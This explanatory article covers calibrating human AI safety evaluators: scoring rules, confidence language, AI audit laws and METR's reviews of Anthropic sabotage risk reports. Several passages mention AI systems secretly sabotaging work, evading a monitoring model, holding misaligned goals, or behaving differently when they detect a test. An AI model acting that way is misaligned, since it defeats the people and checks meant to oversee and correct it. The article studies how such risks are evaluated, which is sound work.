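# Training human evaluators to give calibrated judgements and confidence levels about AI safety

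## What AI safety evaluators are asked to judge

AI safety evaluation assesses whether an AI system, or the way a company builds and runs it, is likely to cause serious harm. Software does much of the measuring, but people still have to decide what the measurements mean. They grade a chatbot's answers, interpret tests for dangerous abilities, review developers' written arguments that their models are safe, and estimate how likely a disaster is. An evaluator is anyone who makes such judgements, including raters paid per task, contract biologists, auditors and civil servants.

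Evaluators seldom have proof either way, so how sure they are matters almost as much as what they conclude. A probability judgement expresses this as a number, such as "there is a 70% chance that this model could help a beginner to write working malware." An evaluator's judgements are calibrated if about 70% of the claims she rates 70% likely prove true, and the same holds at other probabilities, such as 20% and 95%. She can also state a confidence level, meaning how well founded she thinks the judgement is. A decision-maker should treat a 70% judgement based on a month of testing differently from one based on a press release. Psychologists have studied for decades how people learn to give calibrated probabilities, and intelligence agencies have developed written procedures for reasoning from patchy evidence. It is not yet known whether either set of methods works for AI safety, mainly because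 evaluators so often never find out whether they were right.

### Four kinds of judgement

Evaluators have limited ground truth, meaning correct answers that someone can establish independently of the evaluators' judgement. Some evaluation tasks have a fair amount of it and others almost none.

Rating a model's outputs is the most routine task. A developer gives the rater one answer from the model and a rubric, which sets out written criteria for each point on a rating scale. Say a user has asked which household cleaners are dangerous together, and the scale runs from 1 (safety advice only) to 5 (workable instructions for making a toxic gas). The rater gives the answer a 3. Part of that rating has a ground truth, since a chemist can establish within a day or so whether the instructions would work. Whether vague but suggestive instructions deserve a 3 or a 4 depends instead on what the rubric's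 writers intended, and if they never thought of the case, there is no independent answer. One wrong rating does little harm. But developers train models on large numbers of such ratings, so a mistake that raters make consistently can skew the model's behavior, and an overconfident rater will not pass the hard cases on to the chemist.

Deciding whether a test result shows a dangerous capability is harder, because the test measures the danger only indirectly. For example, a model might get 80% on a set of questions about troubleshooting in a virology laboratory, where specialists average 50%. The evaluator has to decide whether that model would help an untrained person to produce a pathogen. It might not, if the questions were in its training data or if the difficult part is manual skill that no text conveys. A low score would be ambiguous too, since the testers may have failed to draw out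 everything the model can do. In principle, experimenters could find out by giving the model to one group of novices and only a search engine to another, setting both groups a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and comparing the results. But that takes months, and by the end the developer may well have released a successor. If the evaluator misses a real danger, the model is cleared for release without the safeguards it needs. A false alarm keeps legitimate biologists from a useful tool, and after enough of them people ignore the evaluators' warnings.

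Other evaluators review a whole argument, such as a safety case or a risk report. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report is a developer's wider account of the dangers it has assessed and what it has done about them. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reviews developers' risk reports. Suppose a developer wants a new model to write code inside the company and argues that sabotage is very unlikely to succeed, because a second model monitors every change and staff look at whatever it flags. The reviewer can check some of this now. She can use logs to confirm that the monitor ran on every change, and she can plant sabotage herself and count how much of it the monitor catches. But she may never learn whether the developer was right to conclude that the remaining risk is very low.

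Waiting does not help much, because a year without a serious incident is weak evidence that a developer's low risk estimate is right. If the developer puts the chance of a serious incident at 1% a year and it is really 10%, a quiet year is 99% likely on the developer's estimate and 90% likely on the true figure. A quiet year therefore favours the developer's estimate by a factor of only 1.1. Ten quiet years (90% likely on the low estimate, 35% on the high one) favour it by a factor of about 2.6, and hardly any model stays in use that long. Meanwhile, managers, customers and regulators rely on the reviewer's approval, and an overconfident approval can be worse than no review because others stop looking for problems.

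Evaluators may be asked to forecast whether a harm will occur by a set date, as in "Will a single AI-driven cyberattack cause more than $1 billion in damage before the end of 2028?" The answer should be known by 1 January 2029, unless people dispute how much of the damage to attribute to the AI. But one outcome is little evidence of whether a probability was well calibrated, since an attack that an evaluator gave a 5% chance could happen without proving her wrong. Checking her calibration takes many forecasts, to see whether the events she gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, and for catastrophes that would require some of them to happen. The expected loss from a $1 billion attack is $10 million at a 1% probability and $100 million at 10%, a difference that can determine whether an expensive safeguard is justified.

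### Two meanings of "calibration"

When managers talk about calibrating raters, they usually mean a rater alignment session, in which raters practise using a rubric together and discuss their differences until they apply it in the same way. Many studies call this a "calibration session". These sessions are useful because a score is of little use if it depends on which rater gave it. But calibration in the probabilistic sense means that an evaluator's stated probabilities match the facts, and raters who agree with each other about how to apply a rubric can still be poorly calibrated in this sense.

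Suppose five raters hold a session to align their judgements on whether a model's answers would give real help to someone building a weapon. They then work separately through forty alarming answers, and all five put the chance of real help at 90% for every answer. Specialists check the answers and find that 24 of the forty (60%) would really help, so the raters are badly overconfident even though they agree perfectly. The session may have caused this overconfidence if it taught all five to treat the same frightening vocabulary as a sign of danger.

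The reverse can happen as well. Give the same forty answers to two other evaluators. Ana writes 60% beside each of them. Ben writes 90% beside twenty answers, of which 18 turn out to be helpful, and 30% beside the other twenty, of which 6 do. Both are perfectly calibrated: 24 of 40 is 60%, 18 of 20 is 90%, 6 of 20 is 30%. Yet they disagree about every single answer. (Ben is obviously the more useful colleague, because he can tell the answers apart. Calibration alone does not capture that.)

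Confusing agreement with calibration matters more because agreement is easier to measure. It requires only two raters, without the ground truth that calibration requires. An organisation with little ground truth will therefore find agreement much easier to report, and may report it as calibration.

### Laws and standards for evaluators

An evaluator's bad judgement was long a problem mainly for whoever had hired her, but legislators have begun to attach legal consequences to it. On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law that resembles those of California and New York but adds an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement applies to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027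 and the audits begin in 2028. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

How much judgement such an audit will take depends on how the auditor interprets the job. Under section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with that section. Much of this can be checked against records, such as whether the developer published a framework for managing catastrophic risk and reviewed it within the year. (Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.) But the same section also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was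 reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor who takes that clause seriously has to judge whether "the risk is very low" was a reasonable thing to write. Evaluators of safety cases face the same problem, but here a lead auditor signs the answer. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, similarly says that AI audits, unlike financial and privacy audits, depend on complex judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work.

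The act requires "demonstrated competence" of the auditor, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier (the most advanced) models. This requirement does not test how often those people are right. The audit report must cover, among other things, the method, the staff involved and any conflicts of interest, but it need not state how sure the auditor is of the findings.

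Industry critics noticed part of this gap while the bill was in committee. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work. His answer suggests that somebody will take the work, but it doesn't address Linero's complaint about the standard they would follow.

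California's law on frontier developers does not require independent audits, as Cooley notes, but in September 2026 the state decided to regulate the people who sell audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A registered firm must ensure that its team collectively has the knowledge, skills and abilities for the job. Registration requires no examination, and the registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

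Two provisions of AB 1405 relate more closely to auditors' judgement. An auditor that makes claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols must give the agency the basis for them. Each audit report must also describe its own limitations, including material gaps in the evidence, which gives readers much of what they need to judge how well founded the findings are. The agency may adopt further standards of professional competence, so it could add a test of calibrated judgement later. As the law stands, neither AB 1405 nor the Illinois audit clause requires evaluators to train in calibrated judgement or to show that they have it. A companion law, SB 813, signed on the same day, concerns organisations that verify the risks of AI models. According to the legal summary *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, it directs the same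 agency to set the requirements for selecting and regulating these organisations, so the agency's rules will determine what they must prove about their judgement.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much trust an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. The levels are still a proposal, and the Illinois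 audit clause does not use them.

Brundage and colleagues describe the scheme as a way of calibrating confidence in audit conclusions, but they use "calibrating" in neither of the two senses above. An assurance level grades the evidence available to an auditor, much as a confidence level grades the evidence for a single judgement. Two teams with identical access would earn the same level even if one had a far better record of being right. They also recommend a programme to accredit auditors, with tiered certificates, and an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises company auditors in the United States. The programme and the oversight body would be sensible places to test evaluators' calibration, if anyone were to test it.

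There is less agreement about what a certificate should cover. For *Going pro?*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or know AI assurance, the broader field of checking and vouching for AI systems. The interviewees agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each and how to apply it. They did not list calibration by name, though a course in risk management might include it. Some also doubted that certification would make practice uniform enough to be more effective. Fifteen interviews cannot show what the whole field thinks, but they suggest that a certificate introduced today would have no agreed syllabus. The study's glossary also gives reason for caution about independence. It reserves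 the term "third party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review. By that definition, the auditor whom an Illinois developer hires and pays is a second party, although the act bars financial interests between the two and forbids fees that depend on the result.

The newest commitments are voluntary. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded within AI companies and committed Anthropic to the idea. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators should see more, and see it sooner, than auditors who visit once a year. They can still misinterpret what they see, and neither they nor the company will know how often unless someone records their judgements and how they turned out.

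## What calibration is and how it is scored

Calibration is the match between an evaluator's stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. If only 70% of the claims she rates 80% likely are true, she is overconfident, and if 95% are, she is underconfident. These figures come from *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research. One wrong judgement proves little, but according to the same review, something is wrong if a judge assigns a 70% probability to each of 10,000 independent claims and only 25 are true.

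To check whether an evaluator is calibrated, researchers draw a calibration curve. They collect her judgements on claims whose answers they know or will soon learn, and group the judgements by stated probability (for example, 60% to 69%). Then they plot the average stated probability in each group against the proportion of its claims that proved true. A calibrated evaluator's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

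"Overconfident" can be ambiguous for probabilities below 50%. Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, distinguish two uses of the word. In the more common use, a probability is overconfident if it is too close to 0 or 1. An evaluator who says 1% about flaws that prove real 10% of the time is therefore overconfident that they are harmless. In the other use, "overconfident" means too high, so the same evaluator is underconfident. The first use suits safety work better because it treats an unfounded "almost certainly fine" as overconfident, and this is the error that people most need to notice.

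### Intervals

When the answer to a question is a quantity, such as how many of 1,000 planted acts of sabotage a monitoring system will miss, the evaluator can give an interval and the probability that it contains the true value. If she is well calibrated, about nine in ten of her 90% intervals will contain the true value.

Most people's intervals are far too narrow. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that 20% to 50% of true values typically fell outside intervals that should have missed only 2%. In one experiment, students on Harvard Business School courses missed 46% of the time with 98% intervals. Asking another group for 99.8% intervals barely helped, as they still missed 40% of the time. In a different experiment, 31 people missed 42% of the time with 98% intervals, even though each of the 14 questions came with detailed historical figures. On 11 of those questions, they would have had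 no misses if they had used the lowest and highest historical values as their intervals.

Intervals that are too narrow are a bigger problem when an argument has several steps. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite a critique of an American nuclear reactor safety study that assumed upper and lower limits for failure rates at each level of its analysis. If experts set all these limits too close together, the errors compound instead of cancelling out. A safety case that multiplies one estimate by another has the same weakness.

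However, an evaluator can fake 90% coverage by giving nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one. A standard remedy is to score each interval by its width plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it, so lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval. If the monitor misses 65 acts of sabotage, an interval of 40 to 60 scores 20 + (20 × 5) = 120, an interval of 30 to 90 scores 60, and an interval of 0 to 1,000 scores 1,000.

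### The Brier score

The most widely used score for yes/no claims comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was worried that forecasters were choosing forecasts to suit the scoring system, which he called "playing the system". Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that would give them no reason to. In its usual modern form it is

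$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - y_t)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of judgements, $p_t$ is the probability the evaluator gave to claim number $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 if that claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. A perfect score is 0. Someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2. Some researchers still use it, and their numbers need halving before anyone compares them with these.)

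The squaring is what makes honesty pay. Suppose an evaluator believes that a claim has probability $p$ but writes down $q$. She expects a score of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if she writes what she believes. If she believes 70% and writes 90%, her expected score is 0.04 worse than if she had written 70%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if stating one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected score.

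Suppose three evaluators assess 100 suspected safety flaws in an AI system, of which 26 are real. Evaluator A gives every flaw a 26% chance of being real. Evaluator B gives 90% to 20 flaws, of which 18 are real, and 10% to the other 80, of which 8 are real. Evaluator C sorts the flaws into the same two groups but gives them 99% and 1%. Their Brier scores are 0.192 for A, 0.090 for B and 0.098 for C.

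A and B are both perfectly calibrated, like Ana and Ben earlier. The gap between them comes from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones, which B and C have and A lacks. C is also overconfident. When she gives a flaw a 99% chance of being real, it is real 90% of the time, and when she gives it a 1% chance, it is real 10% of the time.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts that correspond to these qualities. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes the result as

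$$B = \mathrm{REL} - \mathrm{RES} + \mathrm{UNC}$$

$$\mathrm{REL} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\left(\frac{o_k}{n_k} - P_k\right)^2, \quad \mathrm{RES} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\left(\frac{o_k}{n_k} - \bar{o}\right)^2, \quad \mathrm{UNC} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

$K$ is the number of different probabilities the evaluator used (two, in B's case), and $P_k$ is the $k$-th of them. She gave $P_k$ to $n_k$ claims, of which $o_k$ proved true, so the proportion true is $o_k/n_k$. The base rate, $\bar{o}$, is the proportion true among all $N$ claims.

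REL, reliability, measures how far her stated probabilities are from the actual proportions, so it is zero for a calibrated evaluator. Despite the name, a high reliability is bad, and it doesn't measure whether raters agree. RES, resolution, is the usual measure of discrimination. It is large if the proportions in her groups are far from the base rate, and a larger resolution lowers her score. UNC, uncertainty, depends only on the claims.

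Siegert also shows that each part is a difference between two Brier scores, and the scores of A, B and C are enough to calculate all three parts. Uncertainty is the score an evaluator would get by giving the base rate every time, which is A's 0.192. Resolution is the 0.102 by which B improves on that score. C's reliability is the 0.008 by which she does worse than B, because replacing each of C's numbers with the proportion that came true would give B's numbers.

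A fourth evaluator, D, sorts the flaws in the same way but says 81% and 19%. D is underconfident by 9 points and C is overconfident by 9, but they get identical scores because reliability is a squared distance. Their logarithmic scores, in the last column, differ.

| Evaluator | Stated probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26% for all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.573 |
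| B | 90% for 20, 10% for 80 | 0 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| C | 99% for 20, 1% for 80 | 0.008 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| D | 81% for 20, 19% for 80 | 0.008 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.356 |

The decomposition works best on many judgements of the same kind, like daily forecasts of rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that a base rate means little across unrelated questions. If an evaluator has judged twelve malware tests, five safety cases and a forecast about legislation, the share of "yes" answers depends mostly on how the questions were worded. The method also needs several judgements at each stated probability. If she states 100 different probabilities for 100 claims, each group contains only one claim, so the proportion true is either 0 or 1 and she gets perfect resolution whatever she knows. Analysts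 avoid this by grouping similar probabilities, which makes the decomposition somewhat less accurate.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to what happened, averaged over all her judgements. Again, lower is better. A judgement scores 0.11 if she gave 90% to what happened, 2.30 if she gave it 10%, and 4.61 if she gave it 1%. If she gave it 0%, the score is infinite.

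B and C both favour the right answer on 90 of the 100 flaws and the wrong answer on the other ten. B's average logarithmic score is therefore (0.9 × 0.105) + (0.1 × 2.303) = 0.325, and C's is (0.9 × 0.010) + (0.1 × 4.605) = 0.470. C does 9% worse than B on the Brier score and 44% worse on the logarithmic score. If C had said 99.9% and 0.1% instead, her Brier score would have risen only to 0.100, but her logarithmic score would have risen to 0.692, which is worse than that of A, who can't tell one flaw from another.

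Both scores are strictly proper and in everyday use. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is better suited to safety evaluation because it heavily penalises mistaken near-certainty, the error that gets a dangerous system approved. However, one careless "0%" permanently ruins an evaluator's record if the event happens. Organisers can forbid answers below 1%, but then evaluators cannot report a risk of one in a thousand, as they often need to for catastrophes.

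### Base rates, blame and rare catastrophes

Rewarding calibration alone would encourage evaluators to give up on telling cases apart. Lichtenstein and colleagues worried that trainees would improve their calibration this way, so they suggested showing trainees their resolution as well.

Still, A deserves some credit for knowing that about a quarter of the suspected flaws were real. Her Brier score would have been 0.218 if she had said 10% throughout, and 0.250 if she had said 50%. Brier made the same point about a forecaster who recognises that a month will be unusually wet but cannot say which days it will rain. Nobody has a table of past frequencies for a new kind of AI system, so a good estimate of the base rate may be the most useful thing an evaluator can offer.

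The base rate can also be too easy a standard. Siegert recommends comparing a forecaster with the forecast people would use if hers were unavailable. Suppose a free automated scanner would have scored 0.095 on the same 100 flaws. B's contribution is then 0.005, and the 0.102 in the table greatly overstates it.

Hedging to avoid blame does more harm. Imagine an evaluator who can sort the flaws as well as B but writes 60% where she believes 90%, and 40% where she believes 10%. Nobody can accuse her of having been badly wrong, but her Brier score is 0.180, hardly better than A's. A proper score penalizes hedging, but this only deters evaluators who care about their score. If her employer dismisses people over a single missed flaw and never looks at their records, it is prudent for her to write 40% where she believes 10%. A manager who thinks missed flaws are worse than false alarms should set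 a low threshold for investigation, such as 5%, and leave the probabilities unchanged.

The hedger's judgements are still useful, because anyone with her record can see that her 60% should be read as 90%. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution, so a manager can correct her judgements but cannot make A's more informative. Lichtenstein and colleagues were wary of correcting people's numbers for them, however, because the new questions have to be as hard as the old ones, and an expert who suspects that somebody is adjusting her figures may start adjusting them herself first.

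Scoring works worst for rare catastrophes. Suppose the true risk is 1% and an evaluator says 0.1%. She has understated the expected loss tenfold, but this adds only 0.00008 to her expected Brier score, an increase of less than 1%. The penalty for exaggeration is also small. If she says 5% when the true risk is 0.1%, so that she can later claim to have given a warning, she adds only about 0.002 to her expected score. The logarithmic score is much more sensitive here. Saying 0.1% instead of 1% in the first example would make her expected logarithmic score about 25% worse.

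No scoring method can make up for a lack of events, so a year without failures is weak evidence for a developer's low risk estimate. Over 100 independent occasions, the chance of no failures is 37% if the risk is 1% each time, and 90% if it is 0.1%. So if the risk is 1%, there is a 37% chance that an evaluator who understated it tenfold will score better than one who got it right. It takes about 300 occasions without a failure to rule out a 1% risk at the usual 5% level of significance, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. These numbers also assume that the occasions are independent, but 300 tests of one model may all miss the same hidden fault.

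### How many judgements a score needs

Measuring calibration on common events also takes a large sample. Suppose an evaluator rates 20 claims at 80%. If she is perfectly calibrated, 16 should be true on average, but the standard error of the proportion is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points, so anything from 13 to 19 would be unremarkable. An overconfident colleague whose 80% claims come true only 65% of the time would still have a 12% chance of getting 16 or more.

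The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements, so halving it takes four times as many. If someone's claims at 80% confidence come true 70% of the time, a tester needs roughly 140 judgements at that confidence level to have an 80% chance of detecting the discrepancy. Budescu and Johnson fit a statistical model to all of a person's judgements together, so that her judgements at 60% confidence help to estimate her accuracy at 80%. This method needs less data, but it requires the model to be right.

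While planning training experiments, Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% when she should say 35% and 80% when she should say 70%. Their preliminary results showed that such a person could have up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test. A teacher who relies on shorter tests may well tell an overconfident trainee that she is underconfident.

Comparing two people's skill is no easier. In a simulation in *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, even a fairly large difference in skill reached statistical significance less than half the time with 100 questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay by a participant in the Good Judgment Project (a large forecasting study), reports that it took about 100 questions and nine months to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Few safety evaluators will ever judge 100 claims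 that someone later confirms or refutes, unless an organisation sets out to collect such claims.

### What a score certifies about one evaluator

A good calibration score based on enough judgements is evidence that when an evaluator said she was 80% confident on a particular kind of question, she was right roughly 80% of the time. Such a track record helps predict future accuracy. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* analysed forecasting competitions and found that psychological traits were useful predictors of a person's accuracy early on, but past performance became the stronger predictor as results accumulated. The score does not show whether her next judgement is right, and without a measure of discrimination, it does not distinguish her from A.

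An evaluator's calibration has to be judged from her own score. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that calibration is a property of individuals, although most studies pool people to get enough data. A team in which half are overconfident and half underconfident can look well calibrated, so a training provider's average results do not show whether any particular trainee is well calibrated.

How well a score carries over to other questions depends heavily on their difficulty. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, summarise a regular finding from quizzes: people tend to be overconfident on questions they get right 50% to 70% of the time, and underconfident on those they get right 80% to 100% of the time. An evaluator certified on questions of middling difficulty might have passed because these two tendencies cancelled out.

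Mixing easy and hard questions can also make people look more perceptive than they are. Budescu and Johnson reanalysed an experiment in which 42 people stated their confidence before throwing a basketball from seven distances. When all the throws were pooled, confidence seemed to go with success to some extent. Once they controlled for distance and for who was throwing, confidence no longer predicted whether the ball went in. The players' confidence apparently reflected little more than the knowledge that long shots are harder. A safety evaluator could build a respectable record in the same way, by being sure about the obvious cases and unsure about the difficult ones, even if her confidence levels on the difficult cases didn't predict which of them she got right.

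Evaluators who estimate long-run risks may be tested on questions that are resolved decades before the ones they are meant to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes, all of them short-term questions on subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. The institute can use these outcomes to check whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of existential risk, but not yet whether those estimates were any better than the other participants'.

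## Saying how likely and saying how sure

A calibration score summarises many judgements, so a manager with only one judgement also needs to know what it is based on. American intelligence agencies have tried for decades to convey this along with the probability, and their current rules keep the two separate.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). For each major judgement, analysts should explain how likely the event is and how confident they are in the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement.

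An analyst who expresses likelihood in words has to use one of two sets of seven terms, and the directive strongly discourages mixing the sets.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability | Top of band ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | 5 |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | 4 |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | 2.3 |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | 1.2 |
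| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | 1.5 |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | 1.2 |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | 1.04 |

The last column, which is not in the directive, shows how many times larger the expected loss is at the top of a band than at the bottom. If the $1 billion cyberattack in the first section is "very unlikely", the expected loss is between $50 million and $200 million. The scale also stops at 1%, so it has no word for a risk of one in a thousand. An organisation using it for AI catastrophes would have to add several bands below 1%.

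The directive has no such table for confidence. It allows confidence to rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts should name the causes of their uncertainty, explain how far the judgement depends on assumptions and, where appropriate, identify indicators that would change how uncertain they are. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule and is ambiguous, because one reader will take "high confidence" as a comment on the evidence and another will conclude that an attack is even less likely than "unlikely" suggests.

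### Confidence labels without criteria

The directive mentions "high confidence" as an example of a confidence level but does not define it. A paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI (2024) released under freedom of information law, traces how this happened. (The paper's information ends in April 2019.)

In the 1950s, intelligence analysts attached confidence to estimated quantities, such as Soviet production figures, much as a statistician attaches a margin of error. Analysts later used the word for their sources and main conclusions, where they had no formula for calculating it. By the early 2000s, they were increasingly stating confidence levels without defining them, as in the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, the flawed analysis that preceded the 2003 invasion. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether analysts properly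 expressed "uncertainties or confidence". The 2007 version of Directive 203 instructed analysts to state and explain their level of confidence, but did not list the levels.

Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low confidence. They all gave the most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question, and the potential for deception. So two analysts with the same evidence and the same opinion of it could report different confidence levels because they worked for different agencies. Senior readers complained of confusion, which led to guidance in 2013 and then to the 2015 rule about separate sentences. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. The paper also notes that analysts apparently tend to default to "moderate".

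The university's researchers offered four options: reinforce the labels with better guidance, refine the concept, replace it, or do nothing. They did not choose one, but they pointed out that better guidance would help only if the concept was sound, and they suspected it was not. According to the paper ODNI released, years of revision had not shown that confidence levels accurately convey how uncertain a judgement is.

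AI safety evaluators have no established labels to keep, so they could report on each criterion separately instead of using a single label. For sources, an evaluator would say whether she read the monitoring logs herself or relied on the developer's summary of them. For assumptions, she would list those that would change her conclusion if they were false. The difficulty of the question depends partly on whether she is judging something she can test this month or that may happen in three years. Deception is as relevant here as in espionage, since a developer may leave out unwelcome results and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

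### Numbers, words and bands

The best argument for stating likelihood as a number is that nobody can work out a Brier score for a word like "unlikely" without deciding what number it stands for. If the evaluator doesn't decide in advance, she can choose the number after she knows the answer. ODNI similarly says in its directive that clear wording lets people check a judgement for accuracy later.

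Numbers also let a manager calculate expected losses and see when an estimated risk doubles from 2% to 4%. If the evaluator wrote "low" both times, the manager would see no change.

Many practitioners dislike numbers, and a former analyst gives their reasons in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*. He argues that even the seven bands demand too much precision, since nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. He wrote and edited thousands of assessments, and in his experience analysts hardly ever used the official scale. He recalls debates over whether an event was "likely" or "very likely" when "likely" would have been enough for the reader. He proposes four broader bands.

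This is one person's experience, and he overstates how narrow the bands are, since "unlikely" and "likely" each span 25 points. But he is right that analysts can rarely justify fine distinctions. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for claims at 80%, a tester would need a record of roughly 760 judgements, which few evaluators will ever produce, to have an 80% chance of noticing that an evaluator's "60%" claims come true 55% of the time.

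Precision near 50% is also worth little. An evaluator who believes 60% but reports 67.5%, the middle of the "likely" band, adds only about 0.006 to her expected Brier score. Near zero, however, rounding can ruin a decision. If she believes 0.1% and her scale forces her to report 3%, she has exaggerated the expected loss thirtyfold. Four broad bands would make this worse. The former analyst glosses his own phrase "quite unlikely" as less than 30%, and if his lowest band is that wide, a one-in-four risk and a one-in-a-million risk would get the same word. (His gloss also illustrates the trouble with words, because the nearest official term, "very unlikely", stops at 20%.)

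A simpler answer to the complaint about precision is to give a range. An evaluator who can't tell 2% from 3% can write "about 2%, perhaps as low as 0.5% or as high as 6%". This expresses the evaluator's uncertainty more openly than "very unlikely" does, and shows the reader how large it is.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of the risk reports Anthropic publishes about its own models. These reviews are among the most careful public judgements of their kind, and in them METR gives likelihood and confidence almost entirely in words.

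The first concerned sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put this risk at "very low, but not completely negligible" for Claude Opus 4. They were "moderately confident" that the model did not have consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Their summary gives no probability for any of these claims.

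METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, calling the risk "low" in its summary and both "low" and "very low" in its main text. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might reason about misaligned goals "instinctually", in ways that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. This "slightly reduced our confidence in the bottom line", but METR did not state how confident it had been before or how much its confidence fell. It also asked Anthropic to identify its critical evidence, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently.

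In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk from a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible". METR added that it would be "less confident" in this conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is more useful because readers learn one piece of evidence that moved the reviewers, and in which direction. They still cannot tell whether, without those weeks, METR would have called the risk "low" or kept "very low" and been less sure of it.

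The May 2026 review most clearly separates a conclusion from the evidence for it. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had that evidence. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

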